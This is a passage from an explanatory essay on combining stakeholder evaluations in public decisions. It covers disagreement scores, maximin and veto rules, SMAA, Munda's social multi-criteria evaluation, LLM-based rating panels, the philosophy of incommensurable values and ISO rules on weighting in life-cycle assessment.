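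Both methods require deciding who counts as a stakeholder. Giving a group its own column gives it influence even without a numerical weight. In Antwerp, the chart gave the firms that hoped to build the road as much space as the city, which would have had to live with the road's effects.

### A score for disagreement

Four columns are easy to read for five options, but a computer can generate thousands of options. Analysts then need a way to find those on which evaluations differ most. *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calculation that does this for designers of charts and screen interfaces. The feedback includes a designer's own preferences, simulations of users and ratings from a language model, but the same calculation works for stakeholder groups.

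Their program, Muse, suggests designs, collects feedback on them and uses it to suggest better ones. Standard programs of this kind put all the feedback into one statistical model, which hides any conflict between sources. Muse fits a separate model to each source. From the designs that source $n$ has already judged, the model predicts its score for any other design $x$, written $\hat\mu_n(x)$, and how uncertain that prediction is. The disagreement score is the variance of the predictions:

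$$D(x) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\mu_1(x), \dots, \hat\mu_N(x)\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\hat\mu_n(x) - \bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar\mu(x)$ is their plain average. Muse still combines the sources to guide its search, with a weighted sum $f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n \hat\mu_n(x)$ whose weights the designer can change. The disagreement score plays no part in the search and counts every source equally, so the designer can see the conflict before deciding whom to trust.

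With the four groups' scores from the street example, the formula gives 8.5 for A, 3 for C, 0.25 for B, about 0.19 for D and 0 for the present street. A council with thousands of designs could sort them by this number and look closely at those near the top.

Some of the variance may come from poor predictions. To show this, Fernandes Junior and colleagues average the variances of the individual predictions,

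$$\bar V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma_n(x)^2$$

and draw a band from $D(x) - \bar V(x)$ to $D(x) + \bar V(x)$. Suppose the street scores were predictions with a standard deviation of 2 each, so that $\bar V$ is 4. A's band would run from 4.5 to 12.5 and C's from −1 to 7. Independent errors of that size would produce an average disagreement score of 3 even if all four groups had the same opinion, so C's score would be no evidence of a real conflict. A's probably would be.

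The score has two weaknesses that matter more for stakeholders than for screen designs. It ignores direction, so a design with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 8 would get 8.5, the same as A, although it would harm three groups instead of one. It can also be above zero when nobody is harmed, as with C's score of 3. A council can use the score to decide where to look, but it still needs the columns to see who gains and who loses. To learn which groups tend to side with each other, it needs a different tool, such as the conflict analysis in Munda's social multi-criteria evaluation.

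The disagreement score also depends on comparing one group's points with another's, which side-by-side presentation otherwise avoids. Muse rescales a designer's preferences to 0–1 to compare them with the other sources. If an analyst rescales each group's street scores to 0–10, every group still ranks the designs in the same order, but A and C now tie on disagreement at 18.75. The groups had seemed to agree completely on the present street, but its disagreement score rises from 0 to about 3.4.

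Fernandes Junior and colleagues asked 15 designers to make two charts with Muse, one using only their own preferences and the other also using a simulator of where readers look. The designers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two, but in interviews most preferred having the simulator, often because it gave them more confidence. Many did not understand how the simulator calculated its scores. The study did not test whether designers used the disagreement score or whether the score led to better designs.

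## Combining in part

In the street example, design A ranks first by the mean even though group 4 loses three of its five points under A. A council that won't accept this can still use a formula for part of the decision. Some formulas limit how far one group's gain can make up for another's loss. Others only shorten the list of options, and people make the final choice.

### Other rules for the same table

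Maximin ranks options by the lowest score that any group gives them. The product rule multiplies the groups' scores. A floor removes every option that leaves some group below a stated minimum, and the council can then apply another rule, such as the mean, to the remaining options.

| Option | Mean | Lowest score | Product | Mean, with a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (present street) | 5 | 5 | 625 | 5 |
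| A | 7 | 2 | 1,296 | ruled out |
| B | 6.5 | 6 | 1,764 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1,125 | 6 |
| D | 5.75 | 5 | 1,080 | 5.75 |

The mean selects A, and the other three rules select B. Maximin and the product still turn four scores into one number, but unlike the mean, they limit how far one group's high score can offset another's low score. Each rule also makes its own assumption about how one group's scores compare with another's.

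Taking the mean requires the groups' scores to share a common unit, while maximin requires their levels to be comparable. Adding 5 to all of group 4's scores would not change the order of the means, but it would raise A's lowest score to 7 while B's stayed at 6, so A would then win under maximin. Maximin also counts only the worst-off group's score, so a design with scores of 10, 10, 10 and 5.9 would lose to B.

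Doubling group 4's scores doubles every option's product, so the groups don't need a common unit, but the scale does need a meaningful zero. If the council had used a scale from 4 to 14 and every score were 4 points higher, A would win by 12,168 to 12,100. This is because the product responds to proportional changes, and a drop from 6 to 2 is proportionally much larger than a drop from 10 to 6. One way to set the zero is to measure each group's gain over what it would have without an agreement, as John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. With the present street as zero, B's product is 2 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 4. C and D get 0 because each leaves at least one group with no gain, and A is ruled out because it leaves group 4 worse off.

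A floor of 5 can mean that no group may end up worse off than now, which requires comparing each group only with its own present position. It can also mean that no group may fall below a common minimum, which requires a 5 to represent the same level for everyone. The two meanings coincide in the street table only because every group gives the present street a 5. Taking the mean after applying the floor still requires points to be comparable across groups. Any floor above 2 and up to 6 leads to B, and no design passes a floor above 6.

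### Fairness in different kinds of group

The rule people consider fair may depend on how opinion is divided. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a restaurant recommender for groups that chooses among six rules case by case. These include the sum of ratings, maximin (which researchers in this field call "least misery") and a rule under which members take turns choosing. A language model trained on 890 human judgements predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable each rule's recommendation will seem, and the system uses the rule whose recommendation is predicted to score best.

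In a test of the adaptive system, 284 people judged recommendations for invented groups of five. Each participant saw the results of either one fixed rule or the adaptive system, for four kinds of group: members who all agreed, members who all differed, a lone dissenter, and two camps. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average fairness rating was 0.82 for the adaptive system, 0.61 for turn-taking, 0.51 for the sum and 0.48 for maximin. These overall differences were not statistically significant, but the effect of the rule depended on the kind of group. With two camps, participants rated the adaptive system's choice as clearly fairer than the sum's. For the four groups with a lone dissenter, the adaptive system used the sum twice and turn-taking twice, and never maximin.

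This is modest support for fitting the rule to the group. The participants were outsiders judging restaurant choices for other people, and they always saw the fourth restaurant on a rule's list, because the scenario assumed that the group had already visited the top three. Taking turns also makes more sense for people who will eat together again than for a council that rebuilds one street, since the council has no later decision in which group 4 could get its turn.

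### Asking which weights would favour each option

Some decision-makers will not give weights. Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen (2000), in *Using Multicriteria Methods in Environmental Planning and Management*, give reasons from their work on Finnish planning cases. Councillors may lack the time to study a problem or find it too hard. They may not want to commit early in a long process, or may fear losing the votes of a project's supporters or opponents. A municipal council can also have about 100 members, which is too many to interview properly, and averaging their weights can lead to a solution that nobody wants.

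Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, proposed a method for this situation, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. The analyst doesn't ask for weights, but works out which ones would make each option the best. Let $W_x$ be the set of weights that put option $x$ first, and let $f(w)$ describe how likely the analyst takes each set of weights $w$ to be. If the scores are certain, then

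$$b_x = \int_{W_x} f(w)\,dw, \qquad w^c_x = \frac{1}{b_x}\int_{W_x} w\,f(w)\,dw$$

The acceptability index, $b_x$, is the share of possible weights under which $x$ ranks first. The central weight vector, $w^c_x$, is the average of those weights and describes the preferences of a typical supporter of $x$. When the scores are uncertain, a computer draws both weights and scores at random many times and counts how often each option ranks first. *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) also defines a confidence factor, the probability that an option ranks first at its own central weights. A low confidence factor means the data are too poor to support the choice.

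Analysts usually vary the weights on criteria, but the calculation also works for groups. Suppose group 4 has a weight of $t$ and the other three share the rest equally. B wins when group 4 counts between 1.5 and 1.67 times as much as each other group, the limits found earlier, so $t$ has to lie between 1/3 and 5/14. A wins below that range and C above it. If every value of $t$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the results are as follows:

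| Option | Acceptability index | Central weight of group 4 | Worst rank at any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 0.17 | fifth |
| B | 2.4% | 0.35 | second |
| C | 64.3% | 0.68 | fourth |

Tervonen gives 5% as an example of a share low enough to class an option as inefficient. B would fall below 5%, although it has the highest minimum and every group prefers it to the present street. The index measures how much of the range of weights leads to an option, not how fairly the option treats people.

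Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, noticed that the original index can favour extreme options that lack majority support, so they extended the method to report how often each option takes each rank. This makes B look better, because it comes second whenever it doesn't come first, whereas A comes last for 45% of the values of $t$.

The shares also depend on how the analyst draws the weights. If all four groups' weights vary freely, with every combination equally likely, A's share rises to 70%, C's falls to 26% and B's is 3.6%. The leader changes from C to A although the scores are the same. Treating all weights as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because there is more than one way to do it and the choice changes the leader here. Tervonen adds that rescaling the criteria changes the shares.

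The method seems best suited to making a shortlist. *Using Multicriteria Methods in Environmental Planning and Management* lists a 1997 competition to clean polluted soil in the Toukolanranta area. According to *Multicriteria decision support in a technology competition for cleaning polluted soil*, a board of eight experts set five criteria and used SMAA-2 to help choose three finalists from nine proposals. The finalists then cleaned a small test area, and the results were to decide who got the contract. The board wanted good candidates with different strengths and could find them without agreeing on weights.

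### The Helsinki harbour

In 1994–95 Helsinki was considering moving its cargo harbour from the centre to Vuosaari, on the outskirts. Planners combined possible shipping channels, roads and railway lines into 25 options. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*, applied SMAA to the harbour decision because they could not use the decision-makers' preferences. They described each option by the typical weights that would lead to its being chosen, allowing for uncertainty about the impacts.

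The city drew a conclusion of this kind in its environmental impact assessment. According to Aalto University's *Mega-Projects Planning in the Circumpolar North*, it used a mathematical model, presumably this one, to conclude that the move was better for anyone who put 60% of the weight on human and social impacts and at most 40% on nature. Readers could compare this condition with their own values, but the city still had to judge whether it held. In the city's survey, 60% of respondents considered the impacts on nature very significant, and 35% considered the impacts on health and wellbeing very significant. These figures are shares of people, not weights, but they give little reason to think that residents put human impacts first.

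Critics questioned the model and the city's use of the survey, and said the city was really moving the harbour for technical and economic reasons. The city owned the project, and its environment director led the assessment. Citizens' groups asked for a place in the assessment group but did not get one. Another company was planning a rival harbour at Kantvik, west of Helsinki, and assessed it separately, so nobody properly compared the two. An acceptability index covers only the options included in the analysis, so it cannot correct for this omission.

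The city had been able to discuss nature as a weight of up to 40%, but a legal limit then worked more like a veto and held up the project for years. In 1996 the environment ministry refused to ratify the plans for the harbour's road and rail links, which conflicted with a site planned for the European Union's Natura 2000 network of protected areas. Planners had to start again, and the new regional plan became final only in 2002, after a court ruling. The harbour opened in 2008.

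### Outranking with a veto

Outranking methods build such limits into the comparison. The French researcher Bernard Roy introduced the best-known family, ELECTRE, in 1968. These methods compare options in pairs and check whether there is enough support to say that one is at least as good as the other. Tervonen explains that weights in ELECTRE act as votes for criteria and do not set rates of exchange. Analysts can also treat small differences as ties, since few buyers care whether a car costs €10,000 or €10,020.

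A simple version with groups as the voters shows how the veto works. Option $x$ outranks option $y$ if

$$\sum_{k:\,u_k(x)\,\ge\,u_k(y)} W_k \;\ge\; \lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_k(y) - u_k(x) < v \ \text{ for every group } k$$

where $u_k$ is group $k$'s score, $W_k$ its weight, $\lambda$ the required majority and $v$ the veto threshold. The groups that like $x$ at least as much as $y$ must have enough weight between them, and no group may prefer $y$ by $v$ points or more.

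Suppose the four groups have equal weights, the required majority is three quarters and the veto threshold is 4 points. Three groups prefer A to B, but group 4 prefers B by 4 points and so vetoes A outranking B. B doesn't outrank A either, because only one group prefers it. B outranks C, since group 4 prefers C by only 3 points. Nothing outranks A or B, so the council is left with those two.

This veto is weaker than a floor because it leaves A on the list and only stops the analyst from claiming that A is at least as good as B. Lahdelma and colleagues note that people can see such a gap in the ranking as a weakness of the method or as an honest record that the options could not be reliably compared. They add that leaving the gap is one way to protect stakeholders' points of view.

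The result still depends heavily on the threshold. At 3 points, the whole Pareto front remains (A, B and C). At 5 points, A outranks B and is the only option that nothing outranks. Comparing pairs by majority can also lead to cycles, the problem behind Arrow's theorem. The method never adds one group's points to another's, but using the same threshold for everyone assumes that a 4-point loss is about equally serious for each group.

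### Munda's social multi-criteria evaluation

Munda favours rules of this type for public decisions because a minority whose criterion has a small weight can still influence the result. In Munda's view, weighting criteria also means weighting groups in society. Munda therefore has the analyst derive a few sets of weights from clear ethical positions, such as the view that economic, social and environmental effects matter equally, rather than take them from focus groups or average them from a survey. The analyst then tests how the ranking changes from one position to another.

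SMAA, by contrast, can include every possible set of weights, even those that nobody would defend. The street example supports Munda's approach, because the shares changed so much depending on how the weights were drawn. But someone has to pick the ethical positions, and a short list may omit one that an affected group holds.

The evaluation also includes a conflict analysis. Researchers use interviews, documents and surveys to fill in a second table showing how each option affects each group. Munda's NAIADE software measures how differently each pair of groups rates the options. It then joins the most similar groups into possible coalitions, adds less similar ones step by step, and shows which options each coalition would prefer.

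The street table is small enough to do this by hand. A simple measure of distance is the sum of the differences between two groups' scores across the five options. Groups 1 and 2 are 0 points apart, and group 3 is 2 points from each of them. Group 4 is 11 points from group 3 and 13 from the others. So groups 1 and 2 join first, group 3 joins them next, and group 4 joins last. The coalition of three ranks A first and B second, while group 4 ranks C first, B second and A last, so B is the obvious basis for a deal. The groups might still refuse to work together, since similar scores are only one reason to form a coalition.

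Munda used the method in a study of water management in Troina, a Sicilian town of 10,000 people. When the team ranked the options on the criteria, continuing as before came almost last. In the conflict analysis, it was low for some groups but medium or high for the rest, including almost all the powerful ones. Munda concluded that the present arrangement was a compromise among the town's opposing interests, which explained why nobody wanted to change it despite the risk to the community. An information campaign came top, which led to the idea of an exhibition on water. The mayor's administration considered the exhibition cheap and useful but politically risky. The administration lost the next election, but Munda does not explain why.

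The Troina study shows why the two analyses should be used together. A council that looked only for the option with the fewest strong opponents might have left the water system alone, but if it had looked only at the criteria, it would not have known who was likely to resist a change.

### Keeping individual ratings beside a total

An analyst can also publish a total and keep the separate ratings that went into it. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, do this for software that generates web pages and app screens on request. A language model plays five users, drawn from a pool of 1,000, who differ in personality, age and technical skill. Each simulated user rates a screen on five qualities, such as usability and control, reads the others' reasons and may revise the ratings. The system then takes a weighted mean, in which expertise and familiarity with the type of software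 can give one user at most twice the weight of another.

Wu and colleagues tested the panel on 7,000 screens that five people each had rated. The panel's totals had a correlation of 0.922 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.716 for a single rating by the same language model. Averaging the model's ratings from five differently worded requests, without the simulated users, gave 0.789, so averaging alone accounted for less than half of the improvement.

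The separate ratings showed disagreements that the total hid. Wu and colleagues used the ratings from before the discussion to rank the 14 models that had produced the screens. Simulated users with high and low technical skills largely agreed on the overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but agreed less on control, where the correlation was 0.70. Some models' ranks differed by as many as six places between subgroups. The discussion cut the average spread of the ratings by 53%, so the ratings from before it are worth keeping for anyone who wants to know how users differ.

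However, these subgroups are simulated. In the comparison with people, the panel predicted the average human rating well, but this doesn't show that real users with low technical skills disagree with experts in the way the simulated ones do.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, separate estimating how well an option serves each person from deciding how much each person counts, which a single overall rating mixes together. They asked language models to score travel plans for two, three, five or eight people. For each of 60 plans, they wrote 55 versions that changed only the presentation, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. The scores should have stayed the same, but they often changed.

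In one test, the model had to state each traveller's satisfaction and weight, and the weights drifted between versions of the same plan. With eight travellers, this drift moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the typical spread in scores, and by 38% or more in the worst 5% of cases. With two travellers, the average was under 3%. Drift caused 2–7% of the total variance, so most of the inconsistency had other sources.

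Weight drift matters most when people disagree. If an assessor accidentally moves 0.05 of the weight from group 4 to group 1, design A, the contested option, gains 0.35 points, while design B, the compromise, gains 0.05 and the present street gains nothing.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to fix the weights before scoring any plan and to estimate each traveller's satisfaction separately. They give more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet. In their illustration, three travellers have satisfactions of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. The traveller at 0.40 has the most demanding requirements and so gets two thirds of the weight, which lowers the score to 0.55.

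They then used these scores to train a travel-planning model and tested it on 650 new tasks. Its plans scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness. A model trained on single overall ratings scored 6.50 and 46.4, and the original model scored 6.17 and 48.1. Training on overall ratings raised group utility but lowered fairness, while training on the separated scores improved both.

Fixed weights are more consistent, but they can still be wrong. Under this formula, a traveller who lists more requirements is given more weight, so people who knew the rule would have a reason to add requirements. But separating the steps lets others see the weights and object to them.

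### Whom floors and vetoes protect

Defenders of a single score can fairly say that floors and vetoes are value judgements too, and drastic ones. With a floor of 5, a design that gave three groups 10 and group 4 a score of 4.9 would lose to B. No finite weight on group 4 could make a shortfall of a tenth of a point decisive at the floor and still allow ordinary trade-offs above it. Maximin and the product have a different drawback. Neither is a weighted sum, so neither can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises when outcomes are uncertain. A council may have good reasons for a floor, such as a right it refuses to trade, but it should state them as openly as it would state a weight.

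Floors also give groups a reason to exaggerate. Group 4 likes C best. If it reports a 4 for B instead of a 6, the floor removes both A and B, and C wins with a mean of 6. Under the plain mean, A would still have come first despite the false report. People who prefer separate evaluations also object that a council that receives only the surviving options may never learn what the floor removed. The analyst can address this by listing the rejected options with the reason for each.

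The more serious problem is that a veto can protect a privileged group. Suppose group 3 parks free on the street today and rates the present layout 7. If no group may end up worse off than now, group 3 blocks B, C and D, group 4 blocks A, and the street stays as it is. The rule gives group 3 this power because the group is already doing well. Munda treats whether to give minorities a veto as a value judgement that participation does not settle.

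It may also be unclear who the minority is. In another of Munda's studies, people living near a planned ski resort expansion in the Catalan Pyrenees expected it to bring tourists and money, while conservationists in Barcelona opposed it. Supporters might be a majority in the valley but a minority in Catalonia, so the choice of boundary could decide which side needs protection. Some residents would not speak openly in focus groups because they feared being shunned or losing their jobs, and some of them worked for a hotel owner who wanted the expansion. A veto would have been little use to people who were afraid to say they objected.

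A council can reduce the advantage of groups that are already well off by setting the floor at a level any group could claim, such as a limit on noise at night. With a common floor of 5, B would still win the street example, however much group 3 enjoys its parking. But the council would then have to judge that a 5 means the same for group 3 as for group 4. It could avoid that comparison when it measured each group only against its own present position.

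## Whether some trade-offs are irreducible

People who oppose a single score often say that some trade-offs are irreducible, meaning that no calculation can settle them. They may be making any of three claims, and each supports a different way of presenting results.

| Claim | What it means for the street | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No available option satisfies everyone | Every option scores lower for some group than another option does | Looking for better designs, then weighing the remaining gains and losses |
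| No common unit measures the values at stake | Nobody can express safety, quiet and beauty in one currency | Showing the values separately, or ranking options without adding |
| No answer is correct | A is not better than B, B is not better than A, and they are not equally good | Reporting that the analysis cannot rank A and B, and asking the council to choose and give reasons |

People's aims can conflict even when a common unit measures them. Two heirs who each want the whole of a £10,000 legacy cannot both be satisfied, though both claims can be measured exactly in pounds. Defenders of a single score can accept conflicts like this, since the score is meant to weigh one gain against another. The lack of a common unit would be a bigger problem for them, and the lack of a correct ranking would be bigger still, because the score would have no correct ranking to represent.

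### A missing unit and a missing ranking

Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers use these words inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for example, uses "incommensurable" to mean what "incomparable" means here.

Values can be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit, while the options are easy to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang draws this distinction in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, where she points out that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Mozart was more creative than a hopeless painter, although nobody has a unit of creativity that covers both music and painting. Similarly, a council needs no exchange rate between lives and trees to prefer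 a street design that prevents ten deaths a year to one that saves a single sapling.

Judging options by a single value does not guarantee a ranking either. Chang contrasts the lazy pleasure of lying in the sun with the sharp pleasure of hearing good news. Both are pleasures, but they differ in kind as well as amount, and the difference in kind could make them hard to compare.

### The small-improvement argument

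The best-known argument that some options are incomparable starts from a hard choice and makes one option slightly better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses a choice between two careers:

1. A certain career in law is neither better nor worse than a certain career in philosophy.
2. The same legal career with $1,000 more in salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
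4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would beat the philosophical one. Step 3 denies this, so the original careers are not equally good.

Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, gives the more ordinary example of someone who can't decide between a Toyota and a Honda but easily chooses the cheaper of two such Hondas. A few dollars matter to this person but may not settle the choice between the two makes.

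A council could be in the same position. Suppose one design saves an old chapel and another gives schoolchildren a safer crossing, and after long study the councillors think neither is better. A contractor then takes £500 off the price of the crossing. If the designs were exactly equal before the discount, the £500 should decide the matter, but few councillors would think it does.

One objection is that the councillors don't know which design is better. Chang replies with the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A drinker who has tasted both can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not beat the coffee. The drinker doesn't seem to be missing any fact about their own taste. Ignorance is much harder to rule out in the choice between street designs, because the councillors may not know how many children will use the crossing,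 and a survey might end their indecision.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Joseph Raz, who made it famous with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, concludes that such options cannot be compared. In his view, a person uses reason to narrow the list to the eligible options and then simply picks one.

If Raz is right, no pair of scores can describe the chapel and the crossing correctly. One score must be higher or the two must be equal, but on his view neither option is better and they are not equally good.

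Chang thinks the two options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor. One small step in one respect surely cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The reasoning resembles the paradox in which taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, but Chang argues separately that it does not rest on the same mistake.

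Parity also rules out a single score for each option, and Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that even a range of values cannot represent it. One difficulty arises if each career gets a range and one career counts as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. The range for the better-paid legal career must then start above the top of the original legal range. The range for a slightly improved philosophical career can't start above that point, because that career isn't better than the original legal one. So the better-paid legal range starts higher than the improved philosophical range. But the same reasoning with the careers swapped shows that it starts lower, which is a contradiction.

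John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares "better" with "redder". A reddish orange is clearly redder than some purples and less red than others, but there is no definite answer for the purples in between. People could draw the line in several acceptable places, and one colour is definitely redder than another only if it is redder with the line in any of those places.

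This view leaves the most room for scores, because each acceptable way of drawing the line gives a complete ranking. In the street example, suppose it is acceptable to count group 4 anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as each other group. B beats C throughout that range, so B is definitely better than C. A beats B when the weight is below 1.5 and loses when it is above 1.5, so there is no definite answer about which of the two is better. An analyst who held Broome's view would report which comparisons hold for every acceptable weight rather than a single total.

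Broome supports the vagueness reading with a puzzle about repeated choices. In spring, the council chooses the chapel design over the £2 million crossing. In autumn, before building starts, it drops the chapel design for the same crossing, which now costs £2.2 million. Each decision looks acceptable, but the council ends up paying £200,000 more for a crossing it could have chosen in spring. If "better" is merely vague, then wherever people draw the line, either the £2 million crossing was better than the chapel design or the chapel design was better than the £2.2 million crossing, so one of the decisions must have been wrong. Broome argues that it is hard to explain what went wrong under the other readings, because each decision would be permissible on its own.

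The puzzle does not settle the dispute. Chang thinks that someone facing a hard choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. That would explain why a council that had committed itself to the chapel should keep it in autumn. But this is only a partial reply, because Chang accepts that people can also drift into a choice without committing themselves. Broome has given up a principle that once seemed to rule out incomparability, after Luke Elson found a counterexample. Whoever is right, a small lead in a total may mean nothing, while a large one may still be decisive. And a council can avoid Broome's trap without any weights by checking what it has already turned down.

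### Weak comparability

Some economists base a method of public decision-making on the premise that values have no common unit. In *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) define strong comparability as having a single comparative term, such as "more valuable", that ranks all the options. Under weak comparability, no such term exists and people cannot avoid conflicts between values, but they can still choose rationally by using practical judgement.

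Their main example comes from Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher who took part in the 1920s debate on socialist planning. Two factories make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, prices show which is cheaper. A planner without market prices would have to judge how much coal later generations will need and whether water or solar power will replace it. Neurath saw no way to compare such plans in a single unit.

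Martinez-Alier and colleagues also use the philosopher Peter Geach's argument about the word "good". A good economist is a person, but isn't necessarily a good person. Likewise, a place may be a good wetland and a poor building site, so someone who hears that one place is better than another should ask "a better what?" Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, repeats the argument and concludes that accepting incommensurability is the only rational way to compare public policies with several objectives.

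Geach's point does not support such a strong conclusion. Chang agrees that things can only be compared in some respect, but notes that the respect can be as broad as "goodness as a career", which may be little more than a list of things such as salary, interest and free time. Similarly, a council can ask which design is better as a street for this town. It may not find an answer, but the grammar of "good" gives no reason to expect that it will fail to.

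The more modest claim, that people can compare options rationally without a common unit, is correct. If one factory used fewer workers and less coal than the other, Neurath's planner could choose it without putting a price on labor or coal. Munda's procedures, with their vetoes and coalitions, go somewhat further. But when one factory uses less coal and more workers, someone still has to judge whether saving 60 tons of coal is worth the work of 100 people. Martinez-Alier and colleagues say they do not believe an algorithm can settle such cases. They rely on a process in which the people affected take part and the assumptions are public.

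### The case for stating a rate

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that Neurath's planner could not make economic calculations at all without market prices. Friedrich Hayek, also an economist, argued that Neurath had overlooked the difficulties this would cause.

Their point is strongest when there are many decisions to make. Suppose the planner chooses the factory with 300 workers, using 100 extra workers to save 60 tons of coal, but turns down a chance to save the same 60 tons at another factory with 30 extra workers. Reversing both decisions would save just as much coal and free 70 workers. The original choices are wasteful whatever coal is worth, and the planner could have avoided the waste by applying one rate, in workers per ton, to both factories.

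Such waste can lead to avoidable deaths. If a council spends £8 million on a junction that will prevent one death, and rejects eight crossings that would each prevent one death for £1 million, seven more people die than if it had funded the crossings. Separate committees could easily make this mistake if each refused to put a price on life. This is a strong argument for using the same rate in similar decisions that share a budget. It doesn't show what the rate should be, and it is weaker for a one-off decision about a chapel.

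Defenders of rates add that people trade such values all the time, even if they say they don't. Parents accept some risk to their children to save time on the school run, and councils leave some dangerous bends as they are because road budgets are limited. If someone's choices cover every pair of options, are consistent and have no sudden jumps, a formula can reproduce them, and the formula implies a rate. Even a few choices set limits on that rate. A council that pays £3 million for a barrier expected to prevent two deaths, but refuses to pay £5 million for one with the same effect, has acted as if preventing a death is worth between £1.5 million and £2.5 million.

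But an inferred rate does not show that the values were commensurable before the choice. An analyst would infer the same limits if the council had tossed a coin both times. Chang gives the example of a judge who has to award a piano prize to one of two players whose musical talent is incomparable. The judge might decide by how delightful their phrasing is instead. That may be a good reason to choose a winner, but it doesn't show that their talent was comparable all along.

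Repeated choices would be a better test. An analyst could offer councillors barriers at different prices, then repeat the exercise some months later in a different order. If they stopped accepting at about £2 million per death prevented each time, they probably already had something like a rate. If their answers varied between £1 million and £6 million, they were more likely making up a rate as they went. It might still be sensible for the council to adopt a rate for future barriers, but the analyst should describe it as a policy, not a measurement.

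### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

Some people will not name a rate for trading one value against another. Raz imagines someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is because refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what it means to have that kind of relationship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum. On his account, someone who takes the money is not acting against reason, but has chosen a life without companionship of that kind. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

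In experiments from 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people can object even to thinking about a trade-off. Participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's liver transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if the administrator saved the child. When the choice was between two children who needed a transplant, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time.

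These findings concern what people find acceptable, not whether lives and money are incommensurable. They do suggest that politicians have a reason to hide any rate they use to trade money against lives, so a council's silence is weak evidence that it has none. Participants might also have been less offended if the choice had been described as one between patients rather than between a child and a budget, since the money for the transplant could have paid for treating other patients.

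Refusals can also mean different things. When the U'wa people of Colombia declared their land sacred to keep oil companies out, they may have been ranking the land above any amount of money. They may instead have meant that comparing the two is wrong, or that the companies had no right to ask. An analyst who records the refusal as a very high price, or leaves it out of an average, loses these distinctions. It is better to report the refusal and the reason for it, and let whoever has the authority decide whether to treat it as a limit on the options.

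### Weighting in public environmental claims

International standards for environmental comparisons already restrict weighting. In a life-cycle assessment, an analyst adds up a product's potential environmental effects, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal, and reports them in separate categories, such as climate change and toxicity. ISO 14044 (2006) lets analysts weight these categories into one score, but not if they intend to tell the public that one product is better than, or as good as, a competing product with the same function. Such a claim is a "comparative assertion", a term defined in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2025), which adopts the text of ISO 14044 unchanged.

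According to Pizzol et al. (2016), the standard bars weighting from these studies on the grounds that it is "not scientifically based" and depends on value choices. A 2022 ISO document gives guidance on producing single scores, but for the same reason ISO declines to recommend any set of weights.

The rule stops a manufacturer from presenting its own priorities to the public as a scientific result. It does not imply that climate change and toxicity are incomparable, and companies may still weight them for internal decisions. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the rule in its product-comparison tool, BEES. The tool offers several sets of weights to help users interpret results, but NIST tells anyone making an environmental claim to use the unweighted results.

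The consultancy PRé Sustainability says in *Weighting* that the rule makes sense because consumers would not know what a weighted score implies, but that anyone who decides on several criteria makes value judgements, with or without weights. A shopper who compares two shirts across 16 categories must ignore most of them or weigh them in some way. The rule keeps the manufacturer's weights out of the comparison, but it doesn't help the shopper find better ones.

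The European Union's Product Environmental Footprint, by contrast, weights 16 categories into a single score. In a 2021 recommendation, the European Commission encouraged governments and companies to use the method but did not require it. By its own terms, ISO 14044 is not intended for regulatory purposes, so the EU is free to set a different rule for its own policies.

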